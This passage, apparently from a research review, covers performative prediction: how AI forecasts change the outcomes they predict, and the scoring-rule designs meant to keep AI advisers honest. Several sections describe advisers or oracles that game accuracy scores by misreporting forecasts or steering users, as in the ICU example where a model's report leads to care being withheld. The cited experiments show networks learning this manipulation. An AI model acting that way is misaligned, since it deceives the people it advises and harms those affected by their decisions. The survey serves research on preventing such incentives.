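Nearly all the experimental evidence is simulated. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data each one produced. They say such a record would cover only the models someone had tried, and could be very expensive or unethical to collect. Most experiments add an invented response to a fixed set of real data, as in the credit simulation, where the researchers chose ε themselves. The survey cites two studies with real data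 on predictions that change only outcomes, but neither dataset is public.

These simulations are good checks on the mathematics, but they can't show whether real borrowers or doctors respond weakly enough for retraining to settle. An organisation can examine this directly by comparing successive versions of its model. If the versions keep alternating, the feedback may be too strong. If they barely change, the model may be close to stable, but it could still predict a risk of 35.7% when the untreated risk is 50%.

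### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy and robustness, addresses feedback loops without mentioning stability. It applies to high-risk systems, including many that score people for credit, jobs or education. If such a system continues to learn after launch, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

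The article sets no numerical limit and names no test. Showing that a model is stable would be weak evidence of compliance, because its outputs can keep distorting its training data after the scores stop changing. A holdout group would provide better evidence. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed in use until its developers replace it with a retrained version each year. Yearly retraining can produce the same bias as continuous learning, as the hospital examples show.

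The requirement does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as sepsis alarms sold as medical devices.

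## How should AI advice be scored when people act on it?

An AI system that advises people can sometimes improve its accuracy score by changing what they do. In the coin example, the model with the lowest performative risk overstated the probabilities because this made the outcomes easier to predict. An AI adviser could learn to do the same if developers reward it for accuracy on outcomes that its advice affects. Researchers have proposed several scoring methods that remove this incentive, but each needs something users may not have, such as a willingness to act at random or a second forecaster.

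### Why a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. The Brier score is one such rule. As in the coin example, its expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the report and q is the event's probability.

A weather forecaster can't change the event's true probability, q, so the expected loss is lowest when the reported probability, p, equals q. If people act on the report, q depends on p, and the forecaster can also reduce the part of the loss that comes from the event's own uncertainty. That part is largest when q is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so the score rewards forecasts that push q toward either extreme.

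Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out how large the distortion can be. They count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the event's probability once people have seen the forecast. Let L be the most that this probability can change per point of change in the forecast. If L is below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, p*. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring report p satisfies

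|p − q| ≤ L × |p − ½|

|p − p*| ≤ L / (1 − L) × |p − ½|.

The coin example reaches both limits. With L = 0.1, the best-scoring report is 75%, which is 2.5 percentage points above the actual rate and 2.8 points above the self-consistent forecast. Stronger feedback allows much larger errors. Suppose 60% is self-consistent, and each extra point of forecast adds half a point to the event's probability. Reporting 100% makes the event happen 80% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.20, the lowest of any report. An honest report of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24.

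A second problem arises when several forecasts are self-consistent. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run will match it. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected loss, 0.09, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The best-scoring report is that a run is certain. Under the paper's formula for readers' reactions, that report leads to a 94.6% chance of a run, higher than after either of those forecasts, but its expected loss is only 0.054.

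Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. A strictly proper rule is one under which honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule fails for some reaction to the forecast. If the reaction is a randomly drawn smooth curve, the best-scoring report almost never matches the probabilities that result once people react to it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

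For yes-or-no events with a known limit on the forecaster's influence, scoring rules can keep the best report as close to the truth as the evaluator likes. But these rules must penalize the same small error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. An expert might win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

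These theorems assume a forecaster that knows its own influence and always picks the best-scoring report. To see how large typical errors might be, the team also simulated 948 random reactions to a forecast with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the distance created by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. It was 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast.

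### Would a trained AI system exploit this?

Ordinary training gives a model no credit for changing outcomes, because developers compare its predictions with outcomes that have already happened and then adjust the predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this training leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, like the stable models in the previous section.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a model could still come to exploit its influence. It might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might unintentionally select for influence by keeping whichever of many models scores best. A model trained only on historical data might still aim to score well when used in a setting where it can affect the outcome. Future developers might also use methods other than the usual gradual adjustment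 to train models. An evaluator therefore needs to know how developers trained and selected a model, as well as how they score it.

### Advice on which action to take

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action removes much of the forecast's influence on the outcome it predicts. At Hospital A, a forecast of 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it stays correct whatever the doctors decide, although no single risk score stayed correct when they used a cut-off to decide whom to treat. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the general condition that the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and nothing unrecorded may influence both the action and the outcome.

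Even when correct forecasts exist, the score may reward false ones. Suppose action A succeeds 5% of the time and action B succeeds 50% of the time, and the user always picks the action with the higher forecast. If the adviser reports both numbers honestly, the user picks B, and the expected Brier loss for the chosen action is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser instead reports 4% for B, the user picks A, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false forecast reduces the adviser's expected loss by 81% but lowers the user's chance of success from 50% to 5%.

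The user can't detect an error in the adviser's 4% forecast for action B from their records, because nobody tries B. Action A succeeds 5% of the time, as the adviser predicted, so the advice looks perfectly calibrated. Lenders likewise have no repayment outcomes for applicants they refused, but here the adviser caused people to reject B.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published a similar example in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem if the user always picks the action with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that no ordinary proper scoring rule rewards correct forecasts for every way users might respond to them.

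Hudson describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model reports one number for these patients, it scores best by reporting exactly 70%. They then don't get the extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected loss is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any report that triggers the care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the extra care doesn't help. The model scores best by reporting a 90% risk without the care and an even higher risk with it, so the doctors again withhold it.

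### Paying the adviser for results

A user who can put a value on every outcome can reward the adviser for the result instead of for accuracy. If the adviser gets one point whenever the chosen action succeeds, its expected score is 0.50 when the user picks B and 0.05 when the user picks A.

This gives the adviser a reason to steer the user to B, but not to report B's chance accurately, since any number above the forecast for A has the same effect. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy, which must be smaller than the difference in value between the actions, here 0.45 points. Suppose the bonus is 0.4 × (1 − Brier loss). Honest advice then scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 points on average, while the false report about B scores 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43. The forecast for the rejected action can still be wrong, because the score doesn't depend on its exact value.

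Hudson objects that people often can't specify how much they value every outcome, and that some outcomes could change their values or their ability to report them. For example, a hospital can count deaths but may not be able to say how many extra days in intensive care would be as bad as one death.

An adviser may also care which action the user picks. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall if rain is likely and in the park otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever they gain from the mayor's decision, so that the payment and the gain together depend only on accuracy. The mayor must know how much the forecaster gains. Boutilier also proves limits on how far the forecaster will misreport, and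 how much worse the decision can be, when the mayor knows the gain only roughly.

### Giving every action a chance

Decision markets, in which several forecasters predict the results of each action before someone chooses, deal with the missing outcomes by making every action possible. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe the method, which Yiling Chen and others had earlier proved to reward honesty. The user chooses at random, usually giving the most promising action by far the highest probability. The user then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action that came up. If action a has probability φₐ and its forecast has an expected score of sₐ, the forecaster expects

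Σ φₐ × (sₐ / φₐ) = Σ sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. This is inverse-probability weighting, with scores in place of patients.

Suppose the user picks the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Honest advice now has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.0475, or about 0.30. Reporting 4% for B raises it to 0.51, because the user sometimes tries B anyway and the error then counts 20 times over. The trouble is that the honest adviser's score also varies wildly:

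| What happens | Chance | Brier loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User picks B | 95% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| User picks A, which fails | 4.75% | 0.0025 | 20 | 0.05 |
| User picks A, which succeeds | 0.25% | 0.90 | 20 | 18.05 |

In one decision out of 400, the advice is correct but the loss is about 60 times the average. An evaluator would need roughly 1,600 decisions from each adviser to have an 80% chance of telling the honest adviser from the dishonest one.

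Keeping the predictions honest also means the user makes worse decisions. Picking A 5% of the time loses about two successes per 100 decisions. Lowering its chance to 1% would reduce this loss to about half a success, but would raise the weight to 100. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and may be unwilling to take a terrible action even occasionally. A hospital, for example, should not give a patient a treatment it expects to be fatal in order to score its software fairly.

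Wang and Pfeiffer show how to run such a market with contracts. In an ordinary prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and its price reflects the traders' estimate of the event's probability. In their version, a contract on A's success pays $20 if the user picks A and it succeeds, because the user has a 5% chance of picking A. Traders can't lose more than they spend, but the organiser takes on a large risk. If traders buy 1,000 contracts at five cents each, the organiser receives $50 and may have to pay out $20,000.

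Boeken and colleagues propose another correction, which doesn't require the user to try every action. It drops the part of the Brier score that rewards predictable outcomes and keeps only (p − q)². An evaluator can estimate this from n cases with the same forecast p and an observed event rate r:

(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1).

The second term removes the error that chance alone would produce. In the coin example, the stable model would score better than the one that exaggerates. The score also removes the adviser's reason to lie about B, since correct forecasts for the chosen action score zero whether the user picks A or B. However, it gives the adviser no reason to be honest about the rejected action, and it is noisy for small groups of forecasts. If 29 events follow 40 forecasts of 75%, the estimated squared error is −0.004, although the true value cannot be negative.

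### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a different approach. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Their concern is that a very capable oracle might use its answers to manipulate people, so they propose a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing from being read:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anybody will see it.
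2. If people will see the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before they read it.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The hidden answers resemble a holdout group, but they are also the only answers that are rewarded, so the best-scoring answer is the expected outcome when nobody reads it. In the newspaper example, this would be the chance of a run on the bank if the newspaper published no forecast.

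The researchers trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions, as intended, but not on visible ones. Under these rules, a network that predicts profits perfectly when its predictions are hidden has a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 when they are visible. This result was observed in a trained model, but the economy was invented and the reaction to predictions was known.

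Whether that error matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that become false once people act on them, which a counterfactual oracle can give. But someone deciding whether to invest in one of the companies needs to know its profit after the prediction becomes public. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads such an oracle's answer is, by definition, no longer in the situation it describes.

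Even when an oracle's answer stays hidden, other forecasts can influence the outcome it predicts. If the user asks a second oracle, the first scores best by predicting what will happen after the user reads the second answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. That rule is hard to enforce when many companies run their own oracles on the same stock market, because hiding one company's answer doesn't hide the others. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise warns that the design's safety depends on how oracles interact and on exactly which unread-answer scenario the model uses for its prediction.

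Hiding answers does harm when the answers matter most. If an oracle answers 1,000 questions a year and 1% of its answers are hidden, only about ten count towards its score, and people must act without advice in those cases. For some questions, people must also do something they might not otherwise have done. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

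*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the idea also works for a system that predicts sequences and has no reward function. In the design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, answers are hidden only in the oracle's internal model, so no real answers are discarded. The oracle's answers are then only as good as its model of a world without those answers.

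### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids both random choices and hidden answers by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own proper score minus the average score of the others:

score of i = s(i) − average of s(j) over the other forecasters j.

If the user picks an action with a more predictable outcome, every forecaster's proper score improves equally, so the gain cancels out when their scores are compared. A forecaster can outscore its rivals only by being more accurate.

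In the two-action example, suppose the user believes the more favourable of two forecasts for each action. If one forecaster dishonestly reports 4% for B and the other reports 50%, the user picks B, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.21 on average. If both report 4%, the user picks A and they tie. But each has an incentive to report 50% instead, because the user would then pick B and that forecaster would win by 0.21. Exaggerating A's chances fails too, because the user would pick A and expose the error.

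Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the user picks the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. No other kind of rule that treats outcomes alike can guarantee this. The main assumption is that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If two copies of one model share a mistaken belief, neither copy's forecasts would ever reveal the other's error.

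A user who is reluctant to believe only the more favourable of two conflicting forecasts can average them instead, which also works under standard assumptions about the user's preferences. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail, because one forecaster may be unable to correct the average if the others all underrate the best action. To fix this, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024, preprint) proposes leaving each forecaster out of the average with a small probability. Users who also want honest forecasts for actions they don't take can choose at random, but only among actions they would be willing to take anyway.

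The experiments used neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. By design, training rewarded each network for the effect of its predictions on a simulated user's choice. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the user's chosen action than networks trained with it. However, their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Scoring only the chosen actions would therefore have favored the networks that gave worse advice.

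In a second experiment, competition also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned. Competition worked fastest when the two forecasts differed slightly, so Hudson randomly switched off parts of one network to create such differences. Because these forecasts disagreed, unlike those in the theorem, the result is some evidence that the method works despite small differences in information. The setup was too small to show whether it would also work despite the larger differences between commercial models.

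### Forecasting a stand-in for the outcome

The user can also score the adviser on something the decision can't change. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) gives the example of a company choosing which of two products to launch. The company has private evidence about one of them and asks experts to forecast what that evidence shows. It scores their forecasts against the evidence immediately, then launches whichever product looks better.

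Suppose each piece of evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail, and success is initially as likely as failure. An expert with favourable evidence should put the chance of success at 67%. The chance that the company's own evidence is favourable is then

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or 56%. The company can work backwards from 56% to 67%. The expert has no reason to influence the launch, because the score doesn't depend on it.

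A hospital might apply this to sepsis by scoring an AI adviser on the result of a blood culture taken before treatment, because later antibiotics can't change that result. But the culture shows whether bacteria were in the blood, which is only loosely related to whether the patient would have collapsed without treatment.

The method assumes that, given the truth about the product, the company's evidence is independent of the experts' evidence, and that nobody leaks the company's evidence. A company without evidence of its own can get it from one expert by offering a share of the profits, or from two experts by checking their reports against each other, provided they don't collude with the rest. In simulations with three learning agents and two actions, decisions became as good as those of a statistician with all the evidence after about five million rounds. The simulated agents had simple,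 known kinds of evidence, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, but tries to stop it from choosing among several answers that would each prove accurate if given. In his example, investors and employees react to a forecast of a startup's success, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would prove accurate once announced. By picking one, the oracle partly decides the company's future.

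He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the chance of success if people receive the set C. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ is part of C}.

If people act on any part of the oracle's set of probabilities, the resulting probability is still in the set, and every value in the set can come about this way. The empty set counts as a part, so the answer always includes the baseline, which is the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists. A fixed rule determines it, so the oracle has no choice over its answer.

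If the oracle must report an interval, that interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly, provided two conditions hold. First, the chance of success must change continuously with the forecast and never fall as the forecast rises. Second, people's reaction to a range must fall within the reactions that its individual values would provoke. With a baseline of 40%, the startup's interval would be 10% to 40%.

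In the paper's worked startup example, uncertainty unsettles the founder, which breaks the second condition. The smallest set is then the range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. If the set must include every self-consistent forecast, it runs from 10% to 90%, which treats those forecasts equally but tells the founder very little.

Warnings that lead to treatment break the first condition, because higher forecasts lower the risk. In the previous section's example, patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat a share of them equal to the score. If the doctors respond to a range as they would to some value inside it, the smallest interval is 30% to 50%. This interval correctly includes the 50% untreated risk but leaves out the 10% risk with treatment, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

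Scoring such answers is also difficult because ordinary proper scoring rules aren't designed for sets. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict what would happen after each possible answer and scoring those predictions with an ordinary proper scoring rule. A separate search would then choose the set. Outcomes can be observed only for the answer people receive, so the network's predictions for other answers would remain largely untested. So far, the proposal consists of theorems and numerical examples, with no trained oracle.

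### What AI forecasting tests measure

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems forecast the same public events. Such contests need questions whose answers anyone can check later. The comparison is fair because all entrants are predicting the same outcome, and one AI system's forecast seldom changes it.

The scores are therefore good evidence of skill at predicting events the forecaster doesn't influence. They can't show whether a bot would stay accurate if a hospital or government acted on its forecasts, or whether it would recommend the better of two actions.

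Conditional questions are closer to advice. A test might ask whether unemployment will exceed 5% if the central bank raises interest rates, and cancel the question if it doesn't. The cancelled forecasts go unscored, like the forecast for action B. If officials never see the answers, this doesn't discourage honest forecasts, but the scores may still be misleading because the economy is already different when central banks choose to raise rates. If officials do use the answers, forecasters improve their scores by steering officials towards the policy whose result is easier to predict.

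A tournament that ranks forecasters by how far they beat the average of the others already uses the kind of score Hudson recommends. His guarantee also requires that someone use one of his rules to choose an action based on the forecasts, and that the forecasters care only about their scores. A company that sells its bot's advice after winning a tournament may care about much more than its score.
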